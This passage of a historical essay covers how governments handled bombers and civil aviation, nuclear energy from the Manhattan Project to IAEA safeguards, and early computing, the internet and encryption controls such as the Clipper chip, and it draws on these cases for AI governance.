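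The league was active in homes and schools. Each apartment building was supposed to elect a warden, who assigned neighbours to fight fires and reported to a block warden. School mathematics lessons covered the paths and explosive power of bombs. In public shows called "Kiel in Flames", firefighters rescued actors from a burning wooden town before someone threw tear gas into the crowd. A law of May 1935 let the authorities compel anyone to take a course, and people who disobeyed the league could be fined or imprisoned. Even so, letters and diaries from the period show that many Germans ignored or disliked its instructions.

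Frightening forecasts drove such preparations. In 1932 a German engineer warned the authorities in Baden-Württemberg that French aircraft could kill 600,000 people in a single day. British officials produced a similar death toll, though over a longer period, with a simple formula:

expected casualties = tons of bombs × casualties per ton

German aircraft dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain during the First World War, causing about 4,800 deaths and injuries, or 16 casualties per ton. Planners instead used a figure of 50 per ton, based on the much deadlier raids on London, and assumed that about a third of the casualties would die. In 1937 they expected a 60-day attack to kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million, which implies 36,000 tons of bombs at that rate.

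By the Munich crisis of September 1938, the British government had distributed about 38 million gas masks. When war began a year later, the government moved about 1.5 million people, mostly children and mothers, out of the cities in a few days. The expected blow did not follow. German bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain during the Blitz of 1940–41, and enemy air attack, including flying bombs and rockets, killed about 60,000 in the whole war. Neither side used gas against the other's cities. Psychiatrists had predicted millions of mental breakdowns, but hospitals did not receive patients on that scale.

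The forecasters had extrapolated from a few raids on people with little shelter or warning. They had also assumed that fighters could not find bombers in such a large sky. By 1940 radar let British controllers direct fighters towards approaching aircraft, and German daylight losses became too heavy to sustain.

Bombing was still terrible where an attacker had enough aircraft and the defences had failed. Allied bombing killed an estimated 350,000 to 600,000 people in Germany over more than five years. An American raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed perhaps 100,000 people in one night. Interwar writers were right that air war would make civilians targets, but wrong about how soon it could do so and how easily a society would break. Germany's civil defence league had spent years preparing people for air raids, but lost much of its importance during them.

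### The Chicago Convention

The idea of an international air force revived during the Second World War. At Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, the Allied powers included air contingents in their plan for the United Nations. Zaidi traces this history in *Air Power for a United Nations*. Under Article 45 of the UN Charter, members were to keep national air force units ready for joint action. This was much closer to Cecil's cautious plan of 1922 than to McDougall's, since each state would still own its aircraft. The major powers never agreed on the size of the contingents, and the United Nations never formed an air force. Internationalists had by then turned to atomic energy, to which the Baruch Plan of 1946 applied similar ideas.

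A separate conference in Chicago dealt with civil aviation in November 1944. Zaidi's *Wings for Peace* (2021) shows that commercial interests shaped the arguments there and in the wartime planning before it. British internationalists wanted a powerful world body, partly because it would protect British airlines from American competition. The United States had the strongest aviation industry and favoured minimal regulation, which it called "freedom of the air". Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international authority own and operate the main long-distance routes, but the conference rejected this.

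Fifty-two states signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation on 7 December 1944. It confirmed that each state controls the airspace above its territory and left most decisions about routes and fares to later bargaining between governments. It also created the International Civil Aviation Organization, which some proposals for governing AI take as a model. The organisation sets standards for airworthiness, pilots' licences, air traffic rules and accident investigations. A state that cannot follow a standard must tell the organisation how its practice differs.

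The convention does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft, except to require permission before they fly over another country. Governments could therefore accept common safety rules without giving up any bombers. They also had a practical reason to follow the rules, since an airline cannot safely fly abroad if every country uses different signals and maintenance standards.

Negotiators had reached a similar compromise before the Geneva conference, in the Paris convention of 1919. It set common rules for registering civil aircraft, checking their airworthiness and licensing their crews, but left states in control of their air forces. Those rules stayed in use through the 1930s, while the plans to internationalise bombers and airlines failed.

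## Nuclear energy from the Manhattan Project to safeguards

Governments built the first nuclear weapons in wartime secrecy and opened the technology to civilian industry afterwards, whereas aircraft were in civilian and military use almost from the start. A bomb needed uranium and a few enormous factories, which gave governments something specific to control. Physicists first tried to keep their discoveries quiet. The United States then proposed international ownership of the most dangerous plants. After that proposal failed, most countries eventually accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear material.

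### The physicists' attempt at secrecy

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process that physicists named fission. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. If every fission causes two others, 80 doublings will split about half a kilogram of uranium in roughly a millionth of a second.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of such a chain reaction in London in 1933. He patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. Ord (2022) describes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* how Szilard, by then in New York, tried to stop other physicists from publishing after the discovery of fission. He persuaded Enrico Fermi, who disliked the idea, but not Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team reported in *Nature*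 that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on the subject.

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi to withhold his measurements of graphite, which can slow neutrons enough to keep a reactor running. He also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to delay a paper on turning ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that might fuel a bomb. American journals then began sending sensitive papers to a committee of scientists before printing them.

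German physicists mismeasured graphite's neutron absorption and relied instead on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Fermi's unpublished figures might have corrected the mistake, but the Germans apparently overlooked accurate figures that Soviet physicists published in 1940. Secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who noticed that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing and guessed that they were working on a bomb.

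### The Manhattan Project

The American government was slow to act on Szilard's warnings. In October 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt received a letter about the bomb, signed by Albert Einstein, but his officials spent only about $15 million on the work over the next three years. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible. The head of the American programme kept the report filed away until Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew over to ask about it. In September 1942 the army put General Leslie Groves in charge, and the project received top priority for scarce materials.

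Most of the work was industrial. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form suited to a bomb, and it is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it took vast factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Plutonium was easier to purify, but it had to be made in reactors, which the project built at Hanford in Washington State. According to Ord, Oak Ridge received about 60 per cent of the money and Hanford 20 per cent. The laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, where Robert Oppenheimer led the design of the bombs, received 4 per cent.

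The Manhattan Project had cost $1.83 billion by the end of August 1945, about as much as nine days of American war spending. Even in 1944, the peak year, it used only 0.4 per cent of national output. Employment peaked at 125,000 in June 1944, but working conditions were poor and many people left, so about half a million worked on the project at some point.

The government paid for the project and owned the plants, but private companies built and ran most of them. DuPont operated Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The chemical companies Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran the main separation plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos.

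Groves protected the secret by telling people only what they needed for their own jobs. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making. Harry Truman received his first full briefing only in late April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. On 6 August an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, killing about 140,000 people by the end of the year. A plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August killed more than half as many.

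Secrecy also kept officials ignorant. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes an American war plan of January 1946 that called for 196 atomic bombs, though the country had only about seven at the end of that year. Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. The senior science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had correctly suggested in 1944 that a rival could catch up in about four, but secrecy rules made it hard for critics to argue with Groves.

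### What Soviet spies obtained

Soviet intelligence had a summary of the British feasibility report by September 1941, at about the same time as American scientists. The source was probably John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary. In 1943 Soviet physicists learned from spies that reactors could run on natural uranium and produce plutonium for a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed on parts of the design. Few of the spies wanted money. Many were communists, and the Soviet Union was an American ally at the time.

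One Soviet estimate put the material obtained by Soviet spies at 10,000 typed pages. The usual view is that it saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Ord concludes that the key ideas of even a project as well guarded as Los Alamos should be expected to reach a determined rival within about two months to two years, and he warns AI developers of this. He concedes that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and that it had unusual help from sympathisers abroad.

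The dates support his argument as it applies to ideas, but less so as it applies to the lead as a whole. Soviet scientists had the bomb's design by October 1945 but did not test a copy until August 1949. They first had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium. According to the head of their programme, uranium captured in Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year.

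The Americans gave away some of the remaining information themselves. Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army published the Smyth Report, an official history meant to define what scientists could discuss. The second edition left out a sentence about a fault that had stopped the Hanford reactors. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and saw that the missing sentence was important.

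### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Many scientists had argued since 1944 that only international control could prevent an arms race. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to study the idea, and Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired a committee to prepare the American position. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer, another of the five, taught the others the physics. The remaining three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies.

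*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed that an international body own the dangerous parts of the atomic energy industry. It argued that inspection alone would fail, because if every country could legally mine uranium and make plutonium, inspectors would have to prove that a plant's owner meant to build a bomb. Reserving these activities for the international body would make any national plant that carried them out a violation in itself.

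The Atomic Development Authority would therefore run uranium and thorium mines, refineries and the plants that produced bomb material. It alone would study atomic explosives, so that its staff knew what to look for. Countries could do other research and operate safer reactors under licence. The Authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if one government seized those on its territory, other countries would have plants too.

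The consultants hoped to make reactor fuel unsuitable for bombs by "denaturing" it, or mixing in another form of the same element. They admitted that a capable country might reverse the process. Other scientists soon criticised them for relying on denaturing, and it never became the barrier they had hoped for.

The plan called for the United States to give up its information and its plants in stages, but set no date for it to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country able to build a bomb within five years.

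### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. His speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. Under the plan, no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a simple ban on atomic weapons.

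| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Soviet proposal, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | National governments keep them |
| Mines | The Authority runs them | Control varies with the type of deposit | National governments keep them |
| Punishment | No terms | Fixed penalties for listed violations | Each country's own law |
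| Veto | No terms | None over violations | Applies to all atomic matters |
| American bombs | Handed over late in the process | Production stops once controls work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Historians differ over how much Baruch changed the Acheson committee's plan. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats enforcement as his one major addition. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he gave private companies a larger role in mining and refining, and wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything comparable. Baruch's speech supports their point about private industry, since he asked for as little interference as possible with existing companies. The early survey differed less from the original plan, because Acheson's committee had also wanted to begin with raw materials.

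The press was mostly favourable. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported warm approval in the hall, but also that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the clause pointless because only the threat of war could stop a great power that broke the agreement, whatever the voting rules.

Soviet leaders had several reasons to refuse. Foreign inspectors would have travelled through a closed country and located its atomic plants, which American bombers might then attack. The United States and its friends held most of the votes in the United Nations, so a Soviet adviser expected the Americans to control the Authority in practice. The plan's stages also favoured the United States. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its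 uranium deposits, and that under the plan it would have to reveal both while the Americans kept their bombs.

In August 1945, Joseph Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an account based on his files, shows that he followed the talks closely. In November 1946 he let his foreign minister add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal, after an adviser warned that opposing all verification made Moscow look weak. According to the account, this does not prove he wanted an agreement. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

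At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. Baruch's terms made it easier for the Soviets to refuse, but a milder offer would probably have failed too. Few American officials would give up the bomb before inspections worked, and Stalin was unlikely to accept inspections intrusive enough to work.

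### Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years from 1943 to 1951 and call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. They are more surprised that it got so far. A frightening new weapon and a recent catastrophic war made a radical scheme respectable, and for a time it was the official policy of the United States, then the only country with the bomb.

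Support for the plan was broad but shallow. Some backers believed in world government, while others expected the talks to fail and wanted the Soviet Union to be blamed. Hard-headed officials gave the plan influence in Washington, then dropped it as relations with Moscow worsened. In February 1946, news of Soviet atomic spies also frightened the public. Public opinion was already inconsistent. In September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long.

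The scientists strongly influenced the plan's design but had little say in what happened to it. Oppenheimer largely wrote the consultants' report, but he had made a poor impression on Truman, who later called him a "cry-baby scientist". Personal rivalries and a simultaneous fight in Congress over domestic atomic energy also affected policy. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that cooperation carries risks, such as revealing secrets or offending allies. They add that desperate alternatives can also attract support, as when several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening it with war.

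Zaidi and Dafoe caution that they studied only one case and that a single shock could have changed its outcome, so they advise learning from how people made decisions rather than from the result. They rely mostly on work about the United States because historians have written less about Soviet policy. The circumstances were unusual, since the talks followed a world war and the destruction of two cities, and they list several ways in which nuclear technology differs from AI. Their lessons are best read as a list of things that can happen, since one episode cannot show how often they do.

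### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan to the United Nations. Governments with nuclear material would donate some of it to an international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. His programme, Atoms for Peace, spread nuclear technology while controls were still weak, although Baruch had wanted them in place first.

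In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and let the government share nuclear technology with other countries. The following year scientists from more than 70 countries met in Geneva, where governments released papers on reactor design and on extracting plutonium from used fuel. The United States supplied research reactors to dozens of countries, including Iran, Israel and Pakistan. Meanwhile, its arsenal grew from about 1,000 warheads when Eisenhower took office to nearly 20,000 when he left.

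The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in Vienna in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that countries did not use its help for weapons. It was far weaker than the Authority proposed in 1946, since it had no monopoly on mines or reactors. Eisenhower's fuel bank was little used, because buyers preferred to deal directly with the United States or the Soviet Union. At first the Agency inspected only the plants and materials that governments had agreed to place under its supervision.

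India's nuclear explosion in 1974 exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Canada had given India a research reactor and the United States had supplied heavy water, both in return for a promise of peaceful use but without Agency inspections. India used plutonium from the reactor in the explosion, which it called peaceful. India had capable physicists and its own uranium, so it might have built a bomb without foreign help, but the help saved it time. The main supplier countries responded to the explosion by agreeing on common export rules.

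### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and safeguards

By the 1960s Britain, France and China also had the bomb, and President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the following decade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, was meant to stop the spread. It recognises only five nuclear powers, the countries that had exploded a device before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including the five nuclear powers, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave with three months' notice.

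Safeguards are needed because the civilian and military uses of nuclear material are hard to tell apart. Most power reactors use uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons usually need about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both, and enriching uranium to reactor grade takes well over half the work of enriching it to weapons grade. But few industries handle uranium or plutonium, so inspectors can account for it without disrupting the rest of the economy.

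Counting works much like a shop's stocktaking. For each site and period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60, ships 50 and ends with 109 has 1 kilogram unaccounted for. Inspectors take their own measurements, and they seal containers and install cameras so that operators cannot easily move material between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb (8 kilograms in the case of plutonium), soon enough for governments to respond.

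The method works best for whole fuel rods, which inspectors can count one by one. It is weaker at plants that dissolve used fuel in acid. If such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The Agency therefore depends heavily on cameras and seals at these sites.

South Africa was a success for safeguards. Its government secretly built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the treaty in 1991. Inspectors used old operating records to reconstruct how much highly enriched uranium its plant could have made, then compared the result with the declared stock. President F. W. de Klerk admitted in 1993 that the bombs had existed, and inspectors with access to the former weapons sites found no sign of hidden material. Safeguards gave other countries good reason to believe that South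 Africa had disarmed. They did not cause it to disarm, which is better explained by the end of the Cold War and the approaching end of white rule.

Safeguards failed in Iraq, a founding member of the treaty. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place, while in nearby buildings Iraqi scientists secretly worked on uranium enrichment, partly with the electromagnetic method used at Oak Ridge. Inspectors missed the programme because their job was to check what Iraq declared. They uncovered it only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

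The Agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which countries declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of enriched uranium. Countries may decline to sign the protocol, and no inspection system can stop a government from leaving the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

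Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped by making cheating riskier and giving neighbours a way to reassure each other. American and Soviet security guarantees to allies also mattered, as did the cost of a weapons programme and pressure from both superpowers.

### Civil defence and the scientists' movement

American civil defence in the 1950s resembled the interwar preparations against bombers. Children practised hiding under their desks, and cities held annual drills. In 1961 Kennedy urged families to prepare for radioactive fallout, and the government began marking public buildings as shelters. Few households built their own shelters. Hydrogen bombs, hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, made it hard to believe that a city could protect its people.

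The scientists who had worked on the bomb were the first organised opponents of an arms race. In late 1945 about thirty of them went to Washington to campaign against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy. They and their allies helped win a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, although most of its work was still for the military. The scientists also founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which is still published. They failed to secure international control, and many gave up on it as relations with Moscow worsened.

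Scientists had more success in the late 1950s, when researchers found radioactive strontium from weapons tests in milk and children's teeth, and parents joined them in demanding an end to testing. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also frightened the American and Soviet leaders, and a ban on tests in the air was easy to verify from a distance. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground. Underground testing and the arms race continued.

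### The nuclear freeze campaign

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed a freeze, under which the two superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft meant to carry them. The idea was easy to explain, and local activists could put it to a vote. Voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved it that November, while many of the towns there also voted for Ronald Reagan. In March 1982 more than 150 town meetings in Vermont endorsed a freeze.

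Reagan's administration helped the freeze campaign by appearing to take nuclear war lightly. It proposed a large civil defence programme based on evacuating cities, and one defence official told a journalist that people could survive by digging a hole and covering it with doors and earth. On 12 June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York in one of the largest political demonstrations in American history. That autumn ten states had a freeze on the ballot. Voters approved it in nine, though only narrowly in California, and rejected it in Arizona.

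The freeze never became policy. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed a weaker one in May 1983, but the Senate voted it down. Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984, so many voters evidently liked both him and the freeze.

The campaign's indirect influence is harder to judge. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, argues that public pressure pushed Reagan towards negotiation. The timing partly fits, since Reagan began saying in April 1982, as the campaign was growing, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Congress, where many members had backed the freeze, later limited the new long-range MX missile to half the number he wanted. Protest in western Europe probably mattered more for one treaty. In November 1981 Reagan had offered to cancel new American missiles there if Moscow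 scrapped its own, partly to calm European opinion.

Moscow rejected that offer, and the American missiles began to arrive in 1983 despite enormous demonstrations. Reagan's supporters argue that this firmness brought the Soviet Union back to negotiations. The larger change came in 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev took power and set out to reduce the cost of the arms race. Reagan's horror of nuclear war was also sincere and predated the campaign. The movement made it politically damaging for him to refuse talks, but the talks achieved little until he had a Soviet partner willing to make large concessions. In December 1987 the two leaders agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 in total, but they did not agree to stop making nuclear weapons.

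## Computing, the internet and encryption

The American government paid for much of the early work on computers, as it had for the atomic bomb, and bought machines when almost no one else could afford them. It never tried to own the industry, and commercial customers eventually bought more than it did. It fought much harder to control encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, because its intelligence agencies depended on reading other people's messages.

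### Defence money in early computing

The US Army paid the University of Pennsylvania nearly $500,000 to build ENIAC, an electronic computer for working out where artillery shells would land. The engineers finished it in late 1945, too late for the war, and its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

The Cold War kept the US government funding computer development. IBM earned about $500 million in the 1950s from SAGE, a network of computers that tracked aircraft approaching North America. The historian Paul Edwards reports in *The Closed World* that between 1949 and 1959 the government paid for an average of 59 per cent of computer research at six large companies, including IBM and General Electric. At Sperry Rand and Raytheon the share was close to 90 per cent.

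Civilian buyers soon outnumbered military ones. IBM first called its 701 computer of 1952 the Defense Calculator, and most of the 19 it built went to government agencies and aircraft or weapons companies. It then built nearly 2,000 of the cheaper 650, introduced in 1954, mostly for businesses and universities.

The same change happened even faster with integrated circuits, or chips, which combine many transistors on one piece of semiconductor. Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the first ones in 1958–59, largely with their own money. But the first big customers wanted them for the guidance computers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft. The economist John Tilton collected the production figures below. The defence share includes the space programme, and the last column is that share multiplied by total production.

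| Year | US chip production ($ million) | Average price | Defence share | Defence purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | $50.00 | 100% | 4 |
| 1963 | 16 | $31.60 | 94% | 15 |
| 1964 | 41 | $18.50 | 85% | 35 |
| 1965 | 79 | $8.33 | 72% | 57 |
| 1966 | 148 | $5.05 | 53% | 78 |
| 1967 | 228 | $3.32 | 43% | 98 |
| 1968 | 312 | $2.33 | 37% | 115 |

Civilian buyers took the larger share of chip sales from 1967. Defence purchases kept rising, but civilian purchases rose much faster once the price had fallen by 95 per cent. Ruttan argues that computers and chips would have developed more slowly without military demand, and these figures support him, because few civilian customers would have paid $50 for a chip. But military demand was not essential everywhere, since Japan built a large chip industry in the 1970s mainly on calculators and other consumer goods.

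By the 1980s the American armed forces were minor customers of the chip industry they had helped to create. From 1988 the Defense Department gave about $100 million a year to Sematech, a consortium set up to help American chipmakers compete with Japan. In 1994 the defence secretary, William Perry, told the armed services to buy commercial parts where they could instead of insisting on military specifications.

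### How the internet passed to private operators

In 1969 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) linked computers at four research centres in the western United States. Its network, ARPANET, divided messages into small packets and sent each one separately. ARPA built the network so that researchers could share expensive computers. The popular story that it was meant to survive a nuclear war comes from confusing ARPANET with earlier work by Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation, who had proposed a similar method for military communications.

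ARPA also had radio and satellite networks, which worked differently. In 1974 Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published a way to join them, which became the rules called TCP/IP. Each network could keep its own equipment as long as it had a gateway to the others. The gateways passed packets along regardless of their contents, so anyone could start a new service by writing software for the computers at either end. ARPANET adopted TCP/IP in January 1983, and later that year the Defense Department moved its military sites to a separate network.

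The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds research, opened a larger network called NSFNET in 1986 and chose TCP/IP for it. American policy favoured a rival set of international standards, and from 1990 federal agencies were supposed to buy products that followed them. But TCP/IP already worked, and ARPA had paid for a version that universities could get almost free.

The National Science Foundation allowed only research and education traffic on NSFNET's backbone, its main long-distance lines. Companies that wanted to sell internet access to businesses had to build their own networks, and in 1991 three of them agreed to exchange traffic directly. The non-profit organisation that ran the backbone began selling commercial access over the same equipment, and competitors complained that this gave it an unfair advantage. Congress relaxed the restriction in 1992. The Foundation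 then decided to leave the business. It helped set up four exchange points, where private networks could pass traffic to one another, and shut down its backbone on 30 April 1995. It had spent about $200 million on the programme since 1986.

Regulatory and licensing decisions also kept the internet open. From 1968, American regulators required the telephone company AT&T to let customers attach other firms' equipment, which later included modems. They also exempted online services from the per-minute charges that long-distance telephone companies paid. In April 1993 CERN, the European physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee had invented the World Wide Web, gave up its rights to the web software.

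The early internet was insecure because it neither encrypted messages nor checked who had sent them. Cerf has said that he worked on a secure version in the 1970s with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. He could not share the agency's classified ciphers with his university colleagues. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine much faster than he had intended. It disabled perhaps 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected.

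### What governments kept or rebuilt

The United States kept its authority over the internet's master list of top-level names, such as .com, which computers need to find one another. In January 1998 Jon Postel, the engineer who administered the list under a government contract, persuaded the operators of eight of the computers holding copies of it to take their data from his machine instead of the official one. The White House objected, and he soon reversed the change. Later that year the Commerce Department gave the job to a new non-profit, ICANN, which it supervised until 2016.

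Attempts to control what people published online mostly failed in the United States. In 1996 Congress made it a crime to post indecent material where children could see it, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban a year later.

The US government found surveillance easier to rebuild. A 1994 law required telephone companies to make their networks easy to wiretap, and regulators extended the requirement to broadband providers in 2005. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting data from Google, Microsoft and other companies under a 2008 law. Private ownership made some of this surveillance easier because a few firms held many people's messages.

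China went further while using the same protocols. From 1996 it required all international traffic to pass through approved gateways, where the authorities could block foreign websites.

### Ciphers as munitions

Codebreaking helped the Allies win the Second World War, and the United States afterwards classed encryption as a munition, so anyone exporting it needed the same kind of licence as an arms dealer. The rule inconvenienced few people while almost all its users were soldiers and diplomats. This changed in the 1970s, when banks began sending money electronically.

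In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed with the NSA's help, for its own unclassified data. It used a key of 56 bits, or binary digits. An attacker with no cleverer method must try keys one by one, and

number of possible keys = 2^(key length in bits)

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many as a 40-bit key, too many for any computer to try them all. A Senate committee found that the NSA had convinced IBM to accept a shorter key than the company had first planned.

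Academics were also making discoveries that the NSA did not control. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published a method for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The following year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, in which the public key includes a number

n = p × q

where p and q are large prime numbers that the owner keeps secret. Anyone can use n to encrypt a message, but reading it requires p and q, and nobody knew a fast way to recover them from a large n. An NSA employee warned a professional engineering society that discussing such work at international meetings might break the export law. The researchers presented it anyway.

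A 1992 deal between the NSA and the software industry let companies get quick approval to export mass-market programs with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. The numbers used to exchange those keys could be no longer than 512 bits. Netscape therefore made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a message from the export version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations. In January 1997 a Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

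In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. The government did not withdraw its approval of the cipher until 2005, according to HS Today's *Federal Partnership for Interoperable Communications (FPIC) Releases the Transition to Advanced Encryption*.

Software also crossed borders far more easily than cipher machines had. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies quickly appeared abroad. Federal officials investigated him for three years before dropping the case. Export rules restricted programs on disk but not in print, so his supporters published PGP's source code (the instructions that programmers write) as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer,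 2024) considers non-physical assets like these much harder to govern than physical ones.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 President Bill Clinton's administration proposed to give the public strong encryption while keeping a way for the police to break it. The NSA had designed a telephone chip, called Clipper, that used a secret cipher with 80-bit keys.

Every chip contained a permanent key of its own, which the government would store in two parts:

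chip key = part A ⊕ part B

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the parts digit by digit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Neither part alone gives any information about the chip key. The Treasury would keep one part, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would keep the other.

At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key. Each phone's Clipper chip then sent a short block of data containing its serial number and the temporary key, which it had encrypted with its permanent key. Police with a warrant could record the call, read the serial number, obtain both parts of the chip's permanent key and use them to recover the temporary key. The scheme was voluntary, but the administration hoped that government purchases and permission to export would make Clipper the standard.

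In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the police access built into the US government's Clipper encryption chip. Each call carried a block of data that let police recover its encryption key. The receiving chip checked this block with only a 16-bit checksum, so a caller could try random blocks until one passed. This took 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes, and gave the caller strong encryption that police could not break. The delay made the method impractical for most telephone calls, but the flaw embarrassed the government.

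Clipper's commercial problem was worse, because customers, especially foreign ones, had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the American government held. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the plan. Few people bought the telephones, and officials turned to "key recovery", in which private companies would hold the keys.

### The case for access and the case against

Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, argued that courts had long been able to authorise wiretaps and that unbreakable encryption would take this power away without any vote. American courts approved only about 1,150 wiretaps in 1994, but the police considered them vital against organised crime and terrorism. The NSA argued for export limits on the grounds that, although a careful enemy could always find a good cipher, most people use whatever comes with their equipment. If ordinary products had weak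 encryption or none, the agency could still read most foreign traffic.

Opponents replied that criminals would use foreign or free software while honest people had to use weak products. They also thought that a store of everyone's keys would attract thieves and spies. In 1997 eleven cryptographers and security engineers warned that key recovery on the scale the government wanted would be expensive and would create new weaknesses. A security researcher later made the same point in CircleID's *Two More Crypto Holes* (2017). A flaw in wireless network encryption had gone unnoticed for 13 years in billions of devices because the mathematical proof that the system was correct did not cover the attack. If experts miss such flaws in an ordinary design, adding a deliberate entrance for the police makes mistakes more likely.

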